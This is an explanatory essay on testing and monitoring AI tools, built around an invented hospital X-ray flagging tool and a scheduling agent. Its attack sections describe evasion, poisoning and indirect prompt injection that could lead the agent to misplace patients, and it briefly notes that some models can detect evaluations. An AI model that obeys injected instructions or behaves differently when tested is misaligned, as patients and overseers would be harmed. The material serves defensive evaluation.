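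An announced switch to manual work tests whether staff can do it, while an unannounced one also tests whether they notice that they need to. Both should show whether the vendor's support desk or the radiologist on duty has the authority to switch the flags off, which is often unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among matters that still need clarifying.

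Rolling back a model involves restoring more than one file. In an outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) includes software libraries, data pipelines and model settings in the configuration that an organisation should keep on record, and warns that minor changes to these can significantly alter a model's behaviour. The hospital can check a rollback by running 500 archived images through the restored version and comparing the results with that version's earlier results. The tool always gives the same answer for the same image, so any difference beyond rounding means that the hospital has not restored everything.

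Even a perfect rollback may not solve the problem. The previous version may fail a criterion that the current one meets, in which case the safe state is to have no flags at all. If someone corrupted the training data a year ago, both versions may contain the damage, and the vendor may have to retrain the model on clean data, as Kratkiewicz and colleagues note. Recovery would then take weeks instead of minutes.

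### Declining a case

A system can also degrade gracefully case by case through abstention, which means declining a case outside its competence and passing it to a person. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and declined cases. To measure it, a tester removes test cases step by step, starting with those where the system is least confident, and plots the error rate on the rest against the share of cases the system still handles. If the system's confidence is informative, the error rate falls as that share shrinks.

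The table shows invented results for 1,000 X-rays that all show a collapsed lung.

| Cases handled | Missed | Error rate on handled cases | Missed or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 80 |
| 900 | 45 | 5.0% | 145 |
| 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 224 |
| 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 409 |

If declined images join the ordinary queue, the last column is the number of patients who wait too long. Abstention then makes the tool look more accurate while leaving more patients without priority. When the tool handles 800 cases, it gets 97% of them right but flags only 776 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs, well below the hospital's 85% threshold.

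Moving declined images to the front of the list avoids this but creates work. If the tool declines 20% of all chest X-rays, about 27 images a day go to the front, nearly twice as many as the tool flags on a normal day without abstention. A criterion for abstention therefore needs a maximum error rate, a minimum share of cases the tool must handle and a rule for what happens to the cases it declines.

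Abstention fails when a system is confidently wrong. On X-rays of patients lying down, the tool may report "no collapsed lung" with 99% confidence because the air is not in the usual place. Declining the least confident cases does not remove these errors. The hospital can detect this problem by plotting a separate curve for each of its six conditions, since the curve for all images together can look good even when the one for portable machines is flat.

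A tool that overstates its confidence by the same amount on every image still ranks the images in the same order, so its curve doesn't change. The hospital can correct for this by choosing the cut-off from test results instead of taking the percentages literally. But a new detector may change the confidence scores, and the same cut-off could then let through many more errors.

A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs helps only to a limited extent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems, cites a mathematical result that rules out reliable detection in general when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. It also cites a proof that detecting maliciously altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

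The people who receive the declined cases can also be overloaded. Suppose the tool normally declines 10% of images but declines 60% on the morning a new detector goes into service. At 12 images an hour, the number needing urgent attention rises from about one an hour to about seven, while staff are still learning to use the new equipment. The hospital should therefore rehearse the busiest plausible hour as well as an average one.

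Skill and attention are harder to measure than workload. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) observed that automation leaves people to handle the hardest situations while depriving them of practice. A radiologist who has relied on flags for two years may take longer to spot a collapsed lung, or look less carefully at an image without a flag. In a manual drill, the hospital can mix in old images with known answers and compare how many the radiologists miss with results from before it introduced the tool. If they now miss more, having radiologists take over is a weaker safeguard than the plan assumed.

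### Attacks as test conditions

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For predictive systems like the X-ray tool, the goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity by causing wrong results, and compromise privacy. For generative systems they add misuse, which means getting around restrictions on what a model will do. They take the concepts of security, resilience and robustness from the AI RMF, but they also use "robustness" for the ability to withstand attacks. A vendor that reports "robustness" in this sense may not have tested its tool on images from another hospital.

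| Attack class | General meaning | Possible harm at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Altered inputs lead a finished model to a wrong result | The tool misses a collapsed lung |
| Poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model itself | Every hospital that installs the version gets the same hidden fault |
| Privacy attack | Someone extracts information about the training data or the model | Patient information leaks while the flags remain correct |
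| Direct prompting | A user's own input gets a generative model to break its restrictions | A member of staff gets the scheduling agent to do something it should refuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hostile instructions reach a model through material that it reads | The scheduling agent moves the wrong patient to the end of the list |

The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents and describes research on their security as at an early stage. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. Agents need this attention because a hijacked agent can change records before anyone reads its output, while a chatbot's wrong answer can only mislead its reader.

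An attack class is still too broad to test, because a claim such as "the tool resists evasion" doesn't specify who is attacking or how hard they try. NIST's taxonomy sets no acceptable level of risk, because Vassilev and colleagues consider that specific to each use. It does provide categories for describing the attacker, which a tester can turn into a criterion by adding limits on effort, success and recovery. The examples below use invented figures and assume the hospital hires an authorised team of testers.

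| Part of the criterion | Evasion of the X-ray tool | Prompt injection against the scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker access | Can alter image files but cannot see inside the model | Can supply text that the agent reads but has no staff login |
| Effort | Two specialists for five days | Two specialists for five days, with up to 1,000 attempts |
| Success rate | The tool loses its correct flag on fewer than 5% of 300 images | The agent never removes an image and misplaces none for more than ten minutes |
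| Recovery | Staff detect the alteration within an hour and return to order of arrival within 15 minutes | Staff suspend the agent within 15 minutes and reverse all its changes within 30 |

Test results depend heavily on how much access the testing team has. A team with full knowledge of the model tests something closer to the worst case, like the worst-case input tests run before release, while a team with only ordinary access represents a more typical outsider. Vassilev and colleagues note that published results on defences are often impossible to compare because researchers made different assumptions, and that new defences often look strong until someone designs an attack with them in mind. The hospital's testers should therefore know which defences are in place, even if a real attacker might not.

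If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, yet a vendor could describe the system as 99% resistant. Where one success would do serious harm, as in the agent's column above, the limit on attack success should apply to the whole campaign.

Testing cannot show that an attack is impossible. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behavior. The proof about fixed safeguards that NIST announced in June supports the same conclusion. Testing is still worthwhile because it can help make attacks take more effort than most attackers will put in. But the hospital also has to limit the damage from a successful attack. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection is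 possible wherever a model reads untrusted material, and restrict what the model can do accordingly. If the scheduling software gives the agent no way to delete an image, the hospital can test that restriction directly, regardless of what an injected prompt might lead the agent to try.

NIST's *AI Research* describes Dioptra, a testbed under development for measuring how vulnerable models are and how well defences work. NIST acknowledges on the same page that existing frameworks and guidance cannot fully address evasion and several other kinds of attack.

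### NIST's control overlays

NIST is also connecting the taxonomy to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy safeguards, or "controls", which many organisations already use. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five proposed use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

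The January 2026 outline for predictive AI shows what an overlay will contain. For each control, it lists the life-cycle stage at which the control applies, advice on adapting it to AI, and the identifiers of the relevant attacks in the taxonomy. The control for quality metrics comes closest to setting a pass mark. It suggests benchmarks for resilience against known attack types, and organisations are not expected to deploy a model that fails their own metrics. A failed test would therefore have a consequence, which MEASURE 2.7 of the AI RMF does not require, but the organisation still chooses the metrics and thresholds.

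The outline is less developed on recovery. It proposes a control for fail-safe procedures but gives only the control's name and no advice for AI. Its two worked examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so the hospital would have to adapt the controls to its own work.

Progress has been slower than NIST expected. In May, a NIST manager expected a draft for predictive AI in the summer, one for agents by early autumn, and final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October to fit its new terminology, the January outline was still the newest overlay text on the project's page.

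The hospital can already use the outline to decide when to repeat its attack tests. NIST suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, whenever the model or its data pipeline changes significantly, and at regular intervals based on risk. The hospital would therefore need to retest each new version of the X-ray tool, even if the vendor calls the update minor, because a small change in settings can undo a defence that worked in the previous version.

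## Checking the criteria after release

The test before release covered one version of the X-ray tool and used past images. Next year's patients, equipment and software may differ, so a tool that met a criterion in January may fail it in June. NIST's Playbook calls such changes in performance "drift" and asks organisations to record who will monitor and re-verify a system. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which only 9% had a plan for surveillance after release. Even the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019, increased its focus on monitoring them only recently, according to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026).

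### Why a passed criterion can lapse

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three ways data can change. In the table, x is an X-ray and y is whether it shows a collapsed lung.

| Type of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of images | P(y given x) | The older detector takes over more of the work |
| Label shift | P(y), the share of true cases | P(x given y) | Collapsed lungs become more common |
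| Concept drift | P(y given x), the right answer for an image | P(x) | Radiologists start to count smaller collapses |

Covariate shift can lower the tool's overall sensitivity, even if it performs as well as before in each condition, because more images now come from harder conditions. Label shift leaves sensitivity unchanged but can make the threshold out of date. The hospital chose 0.85 because its doctors accepted that 150 of 1,000 patients a year would wait in the ordinary queue. If the number of cases rises to 1,500, a tool with a sensitivity of 0.85 leaves 225 waiting, and the hospital would need 0.90 to keep the number at 150.

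Users may also change how they rely on the tool. If emergency doctors begin to treat an unflagged X-ray as normal, each missed case does more harm than the hospital assumed when it set the threshold, even though the tool's sensitivity is the same. A supplier can also replace the model, adjust its cut-off or move it to different hardware, which leaves the hospital with a system it has never tested.

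### Setting an alarm

A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its normal range. The hospital could chart the number of images received, the share that the tool rejects, the number of flags and the time each image takes. The simplest version, the Shewhart chart, sets its limits three standard deviations above and below the average. If the data follow a normal distribution and the process hasn't changed, each point has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside the limits. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to health-care control charts, explains that the average wait for a false alarm is the inverse of that probability, or about 370 points.

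With one point a day, that is one false alarm a year. NIST's *What are Variables Control Charts?*, a chapter of its statistics handbook, describes extra rules that detect milder patterns, such as eight points in a row on one side of the average. These rules make the chart more sensitive but produce a false alarm about every 92 points. Adding charts also makes false alarms more frequent. Ten independent daily charts with the basic rule would together produce one about every 37 days. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

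Shewhart charts are slow to detect small changes because they judge each point separately. A fall of one standard deviation takes about 44 points to trigger an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations and, with common settings, needs 8 to 10 points. To detect a fall, it updates a score S after each measurement x:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + μ − k − x(i))

Here μ is the expected value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the fall that the chart should detect. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, h. A higher h reduces false alarms but delays detection.

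*KAISEN* (2026), on auditing clinical risk models, measured this trade-off in 48 simulated runs covering 16 diseases. Each run had 40 time windows, with a change introduced at the twentieth. The most sensitive setting detected 41 of the 48 changes, half of them in the window where they occurred, but gave a false alarm about every 10 windows. Doubling h reduced false alarms to one every 52 windows, but the chart detected only 38 changes and the median delay grew to two windows. All 59 false alarms at the most sensitive setting came from 11 runs. A setting that suits most models can work badly for a few, so a hospital should test its chart on its own past data before using it.

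The hospital also has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. In its X-ray department, the hospital starts an investigation within one working day of an alarm, checking the data link and the software version first. If the investigation confirms a fall below the threshold, the hospital turns off the flags for the affected images.

### Two true cases a day

With flags for portable machines switched off, the tool processes about 100 of the hospital's 137 daily chest X-rays (all the hospital's figures are invented). At a prevalence of 2%, about two of these show a collapsed lung. Radiologists still read every image, so their reports identify most of these cases. The release test needed 136 cases for each condition. Collecting that many after release would take 68 days, even with all conditions combined. If a tenth of the cases come from the older detector, collecting 136 from that detector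 would take 680 days.

Repeating the release test every 68 days would also cause false alarms. A good tool with a true sensitivity of 0.92 has a 20% chance of failing each test by bad luck, so it would fail about once a year.

A CUSUM chart lets the hospital update a running score as each true case arrives. The hospital expects a sensitivity of 0.92 and wants to detect a fall to 0.80. With the chart's allowance set at half that difference, 0.06, the score falls by 0.14 when the tool flags a case and rises by 0.86 when it misses one. Multiplying these numbers by seven and rounding gives a rule that staff can follow by hand. They subtract 1 for each flagged case, without going below 0, and add 6 for each miss. The score tends to rise once the tool misses more than one case in seven, which is close to the limit of 15%. The table shows the average wait for an alarm.

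| Alarm limit | No change (0.92) | Fall to 0.85 | Fall to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 374 cases, or 6 months | 60 cases, or 30 days | 32 cases, or 16 days |
| 24 | 1,152 cases, or 19 months | 98 cases, or 49 days | 46 cases, or 23 days |

The hospital chooses 18 because checking two false alarms a year takes a few days, while a week's extra delay could affect several patients. The same chart would take 160 days on average to signal a fall to 0.80 for the older detector alone.

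Before release, the hospital assumed that the tool was inadequate until the test showed otherwise. Monitoring with the chart starts from the opposite assumption, that the tool is adequate until enough misses accumulate to raise an alarm. A year without an alarm therefore doesn't show that the tool still meets the criterion. To check that, the hospital can apply the original pass rule once a year to the cases it has collected, using enough of them that an adequate tool would rarely fail by chance.

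### What to do while cases accumulate

Proxy measures are available immediately because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. The daily flag count is one such measure, but it detects only severe faults. The tool now raises about 11 flags a day, and fewer than two of them are correct. If its sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.80, the daily count would drop by only 0.24. The hospital would need about three years of counts to distinguish that drop reliably from ordinary variation.

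Changes in the images are easier to measure, and researchers have built several scores from them. *CheXstray* (2022) combined patient demographics, information from the image files and pixel statistics for chest X-rays. In simulated drift, the score broadly agreed with the model's measured performance. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) examined real changes, using the start of the COVID-19 emergency in Massachusetts in March 2020 as its marker for drift, and its results were less encouraging. High scores were a sensitive but not specific indicator of changes in performance, so many high scores occurred without such a change.

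This mismatch arises partly because a statistical test on 3,000 images a month can detect a shift in average brightness of a tenth of a standard deviation, which may make no difference to the tool. Concept drift can also make the tool's answers wrong while the images look the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, points out that drift without a loss of performance is still useful information, because it shows that the model can cope with a new population. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of monitoring for chest X-rays, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a change is detectable, whether it is relevant to the task, and whether it is harmful. A drift score measures only whether a change is detectable, so it lacks construct validity as a measure of performance. Dolin and colleagues propose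 separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance beyond a limit set by the user. For the hospital, a drift alarm is a reason to review more images, but only evidence of missed cases is a reason to switch the flags off.

Targeted review means choosing which images get a second reading. Choosing at random is inefficient, because ten unflagged images a day would include a collapsed lung only about once every 56 days while the tool's sensitivity is 0.92. The hospital can find misses faster by reviewing images that the tool scored just below its cut-off, but this assumes that errors lie there and would overlook any collapsed lung that the tool scored much lower. A mixed sample is safer. For example, a radiologist could review all 5 borderline images each day and 5 of the other 84 unflagged ones, chosen at random. When the hospital estimates total misses, it would count each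 miss found in the random sample as about 17 (84 ÷ 5).

Pooling results with other hospitals saves the most time. Ten similar hospitals would collect 136 cases in a week. This assumes they use the same version of the tool, define a collapsed lung in the same way and have the same fault. If sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.60 at only one of them, the pooled figure would still be about 0.89 and would pass. Pooling can quickly reveal a bad software update, which affects everyone, but each hospital needs its own chart to reveal a broken detector. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study, explored shared monitoring for radiology. It describes current practice as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, audits and reports of harm.

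### Late, missing and altered labels

All these calculations assume that the hospital eventually learns the right answer, or label, for each image. Some labels come from a CT scan or a return visit weeks later, and a 30-day wait for labels delays every alarm by 30 days. Early labels can also mislead, because staff confirm a flagged case the same day but discover a missed one only when the patient comes back. The hospital should therefore chart only images old enough for labels to have arrived for both flagged and missed cases.

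The radiologists' own reports are quick but not independent of the tool, because the radiologists can see its flags. Suppose the tool flags 80 of 100 true cases, and radiologists, reassured by the missing flag, overlook half of the other 20. The records then contain 90 cases, of which the tool flagged 80. Its sensitivity appears to be 89%, above the threshold, when it is 80%. The hospital can correct for this by having a second radiologist read a random sample without seeing the flags.

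Such samples matter even more if nobody routinely reads the images that a tool classifies as normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which considers this arrangement in the United Kingdom, suggests having radiologists report a random selection of those images as a continuing audit. It argues that reports of harm are an inadequate substitute because staff seldom file them for medical devices.

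A tool's accuracy is harder to check when it predicts something that staff can prevent, because each case they prevent makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose another tool at the hospital warns that 100 patients may deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 cases, so the records show only 20 correct warnings. If the tool also missed 10 patients who deteriorated, its sensitivity appears to be 20 out of 30, or 67%, when it was really 60 out of 70, or 86%. The X-ray tool largely avoids this problem because treatment after the X-ray doesn't change what the image shows.

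Statisticians can adjust for treatment by giving more weight to patients who were likely to receive it but did not. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that this controls the error rate only if the weights are exactly right, which is unlikely. It proposes measuring performance separately among patients with similar characteristics and tracking the result with a CUSUM chart. This method needs no weights, but it assumes that the records contain the relevant reasons staff treated some patients and not others. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adds that monitoring procedures differ in what they aim to detect, so a hospital first has to choose what to detect. Withholding some warnings at random would need fewer assumptions, but few hospitals would accept this for patients at serious risk.

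### When to repeat the full test

Some changes are known in advance, and the hospital shouldn't wait for a chart to detect their effects. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists new scanners, imaging protocols, patient populations and reconstruction techniques as causes of declining performance. It recommends regular re-validation, a named owner and "stop rules". The hospital writes these triggers into its criteria:

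| Change | What the hospital retests |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Every criterion |
| New cut-off for raising a flag | Sensitivity and false flags in every condition, using saved scores |
| New detector or image-processing software | The affected condition, and the rejection of images outside the scope |
| New patient group or new use of the flags | The scope and thresholds first, then every criterion |
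| New server or hosting service | 500 archived images, then every criterion if any result differs beyond rounding; the recovery drills |
| Fault confirmed after an alarm | The affected condition, on new images, once the vendor has fixed the fault |

A regulator's approval doesn't remove the need for a local retest, even if it covers planned updates, as the FDA's pre-approved change plans do.

A vendor might also change the software without telling anyone. The X-ray tool always gives the same answer to the same image, so the hospital can detect a change by running a few archived images through it every night. The scheduling agent is harder to check because it relies on a supplier-hosted language model, and its answers vary even when nothing has changed. The contract should specify a dated version of the model and require notice of changes and continued access to the old version during a retest.

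The hospital can check this by giving the agent 50 fixed tasks every day in a copy of the scheduling software. If the agent normally fails 5% of them and eight or more failures in a day trigger an alarm, a false alarm occurs about every ten months, assuming the tasks are independent. If an update raises the failure rate to 15%, the alarm goes off in about two days on average. The tasks should resemble ordinary requests, since some models can detect an evaluation. If the hospital confirms a change, it should repeat the agent's full task and attack tests, because the 50 routine tasks barely test its response to a hostile instruction.

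How often to retest when nothing obvious has changed is an open question. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller et al., 2026) lists it among the unresolved issues collected from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wanted baselines and limits that would trigger a review, or said it was unclear what to do once an anomaly appeared.

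Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The hospital's CUSUM chart covers functionality, and its server alarms cover operations. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the literature, which suggests that practitioners see a problem researchers have neglected. At the hospital, monitoring human factors would include checking whether doctors have begun to treat an unflagged image as normal. Rao and colleagues' report documents problems but does not provide a method or thresholds. It focuses on generative AI, while Dolin and colleagues exclude generative models and offer tests only for predictive ones. Monitoring methods are therefore better developed for the X-ray tool than for the scheduling agent.

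### What the proof about fixed safeguards shows

The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 dates from 2025 and concerns systems that accept free text. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) considers chatbots and agents that contain information their operators want to withhold, such as bomb-making instructions. The operator's policy makes some prompts unacceptable. A "checker" is any computerised safeguard, and it accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Vassilev proves that for every checker there is a true statement it can never verify.

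The argument adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all unacceptable prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
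4. The length of that program grows only with the logarithm of n. For a large n it is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x, which contradicts the statement.

Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any fixed policy, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs rather than whether a prompt is unacceptable, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would produce it. A policy of refusing every prompt would be useless, but no attack would evade it. The search in step 3 also assumes that the unacceptable prompts can be listed. The practical support for the conclusion is stronger. There are endless ways to disguise a request in language, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

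The main theorem assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. A second version covers real models, which have a finite number of possible inputs but far too many to test in full. Neither version gives the probability of a successful attack or a method for constructing one.

The result has little bearing on the X-ray tool, which accepts an image, returns "flag" or "no flag", and holds no forbidden information for a prompt to extract. It doesn't rule out the tool meeting a sensitivity of 0.85 or recovering within four hours. The scheduling agent does read free text, so the result is a further reason to rely more on limiting what the agent can do than on filters.

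A separate theorem helps explain why bounded requirements are easier to check. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. No set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action and reject all others, because "never" has no time limit. With a time limit, the question always has a checkable answer, although for some programs finding it takes about as long as running them to the limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was not typical and came from deliberately constructed cases. A gatekeeper can also work from a limited list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The hospital's criteria already have time limits, and it could restrict the agent to a short list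 of permitted changes to the reading order.

NIST draws three recommendations from the proof: search constantly for new attacks, update the safeguards against each one, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. For the scheduling agent, the hospital could repeat its five-day attack test every quarter and set a deadline for fixing each weakness it finds. It should also rerun the agent's ordinary tasks after every update, because a filter that blocks a new attack may block legitimate requests too.

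## Combining the results: NIST's Contextual Robustness Index

The hospital now has dozens of results for its X-ray tool, including sensitivities, attack rates and recovery times, each with its own threshold. A manager or a buyer may want a single figure. NIST has developed one for AI applications, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). It turns people's judgements of an application into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

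NIST tried out the index in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which it announced in June 2024, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. All seven were chatbots built on large language models. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about a tool that reads X-rays, but the hospital faces the same problem of combining results.

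### Three scenarios and three levels of testing

Each application was tested in at least one of three scenarios. The scenarios are everyday tasks that stand in for more serious risks, according to the testing instructions in the full report, NIST AI 700-2 (2025).

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for | Set prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information | 3 |
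| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias | 8 |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | Confident false statements | 5 |

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent them predetermined prompts. In red teaming, people tried to break the application's guardrails, the rules on what it may and may not tell a user. In field testing, people used the application for its intended task and chatted for as long as they liked. Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires.

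Seven annotators also labelled 508 dialogues from the three levels. They judged, for example, whether the application had violated a guardrail, given out-of-date information or failed to respond to the query.

Field testing can reveal problems that tests with fixed prompts miss, such as a correct answer that a user misunderstands. Researchers have run field studies of medical chatbots for the same reason.

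### How a measurement tree produces a score

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. A measurement tree sorts data into nested groups, with the individual answers as its leaves. Each group has a function, such as an average, that summarises the results directly below it, until one result remains at the root. The functions can differ between groups, and their output need not be a number.

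In a CoRIx tree, the analysts first convert every answer and label to the 0–10 scale and summarise them by question. They then combine the questions into one score for annotators and one for users, and average the two to get a score for each level of testing. Model testing has no user score because a single engineer typically ran the prompts. The highest of the three level scores becomes the headline:

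CoRIx = max(model testing, red teaming, field testing)

NIST gives example scores for three applications, one per scenario. For TV Spoilers, they combine as follows:

| Level of testing | Annotators | Users | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 2.29, mean of 5 items | none | 2.29 |
| Red teaming | 3.75, mean of 9 items | 3.34, mean of 2 items | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.58, mean of 7 items | 5.00, median of 5 items | 4.29 |
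| **Headline** | | | **4.29** |

Greenberg and colleagues list the same rules: a maximum at the root, means below it, and medians only in field testing. The published scores show that, when items are combined, the median applies to the field testers' answers but not to the annotators' labels of the same conversations.

That one median determines the headline score. The field testers' five item scores were 5.00 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. Their median is 5.00 and their mean is 3.33. With the mean, field testing would score 3.46, red teaming would become the worst level, and the headline score would fall from 4.29 to 3.55. A developer would then look for the main problem in red teaming instead of field testing.

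A median is a reasonable way to stop one unusual answer from dominating a small group, but here it combines answers to different questions and discards the two on which the application did best. One of those questions is whether the application revealed spoilers, which is what the scenario is meant to test.

Other defensible rules would change the other headlines. The table should be read down each column:

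| Rule | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean for field testers' items | 2.88 | 3.55 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three levels at the root | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |
| Published rules without model testing | 2.88 | 4.29 | 3.39 |

Taking the maximum at the root is well justified because it prevents good results at some levels from hiding a bad result at another. The hospital chose a floor for each of its six conditions for the same reason. But chance errors in measurement tend to raise the maximum. If an application's true score were 3 at all three levels, and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three would average about 3.85. Testing fewer people makes the errors larger, which tends to make the application look riskier.

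Below the root, averaging lets good results offset bad ones. In the red teaming of the TV application, guardrail violations scored 5.40, the worst of the 11 items, yet the score for the level was 3.55. Averaging also creates weights that nobody explicitly chose. Each of the nine annotator items counts for about 6% of the level score, while each of the two user items counts for 25%. Red teamers' opinion of whether the answers were relevant therefore carries more than four times the weight of the annotators' findings on guardrail violations.

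As a result, the headline score changes little in response to the failure the scenario is about. If the developer fixed the TV application so that annotators found no guardrail violations at any level, and nothing else changed, the score would fall only from 4.29 to 4.06. If the developer instead raised field testers' overall impression of the application to match the travel planner's, the score would fall to 3.55 with every violation still in place.

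These two aims may even conflict, because an application that withholds spoilers could easily seem to give incomplete answers. If the analysts spaced the questionnaire's seven points evenly, a score of 5.00 is the midpoint, so the typical tester was lukewarm about how helpful and complete the answers were.

### The data behind the scores

Model testing used 16 fixed prompts, eight of them for Meal Planner. Those eight were all about the same Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with variations such as a nut allergy, a $50 budget or a request for food "the more raw, the better". Meal Planner's headline score of 6.30 came from these prompts, but the application scored only 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing.

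Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. A developer would respond differently to each, but the score does not show which of them apply.

A sample this small leaves a lot of room for chance. If an application failed four of eight independent prompts, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%, or from 1.6 to 8.4 on a ten-point scale. The eight prompts here are all variations on one barbecue, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is greater. A CoRIx tree passes only the point estimate upwards, and the headline score is given to two decimal places with no interval. The human samples behind the index were also modest. Greenberg and colleagues count 19 field testers, 51 red teamers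 and 196 annotated sessions.

The annotators also had difficulty with the most important label, whether an application had violated a guardrail. The table gives their decisions before and after calibration, which is meant to bring annotators to a common standard.

| Decision | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
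| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | none listed |

Among the clear yes-or-no decisions, the share of violations fell from 29% before calibration to 18% after. The totals differ, so part of this change may come from a different mix of dialogues. The counts also don't measure agreement, because they don't show how often two annotators gave the same dialogue the same label. Still, the 111 "unable to determine" decisions suggest that the original question was hard to apply.

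The definition of a guardrail violation may have contributed. It covers both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content, so a chatbot that spoils an ending and one that refuses to name the actors get the same label, even though developers would fix these faults in opposite ways.

Some other items barely distinguished the applications. The annotators' score for low-value information was 4.69 for all three in red teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Three different models working on three different tasks are unlikely to be so similar, so the scores may reflect the annotators' habits or the way the analysts converted the labels more than the applications themselves. This category also had only 65 annotations in the whole pilot, compared with 964 for risk assessment, but each of its items has the same weight in the annotators' average as a risk item.

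The three headline scores cannot be used to rank the applications. Each column combines a different application with a different task, so the gap between 2.88 for the travel planner and 6.30 for the meal planner could come from the model, the task or the prompts. NIST prints a warning against such comparisons above the table. A fair comparison would test several applications with the same scenario, prompts and pool of testers, and report how much the scores vary when the exercise is repeated.

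### Does the index measure robustness?

A score can be precise and repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check construct validity, or whether a measurement captures the quality it is named after, evaluators ask whether the items cover the whole quality and nothing else, whether independent measures of it agree, and whether the score predicts what happens in use. The X-ray tool's sensitivity does fairly well on these checks, because missing a collapsed lung is the same error in the test as on the ward. "Contextual robustness" is more abstract, so a score for it needs more evidence of validity.

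NIST uses the ISO/IEC definition of robustness that the AI RMF also quotes, but specifies that the circumstances under which a system maintains its performance include real-world contexts and users' expectations. Measuring this requires comparing performance across circumstances, which the tree does not do. An application that scores 5 at all three levels gets the same headline score of 5 as one that scores 1, 1 and 5, although only the first maintains its level of performance.

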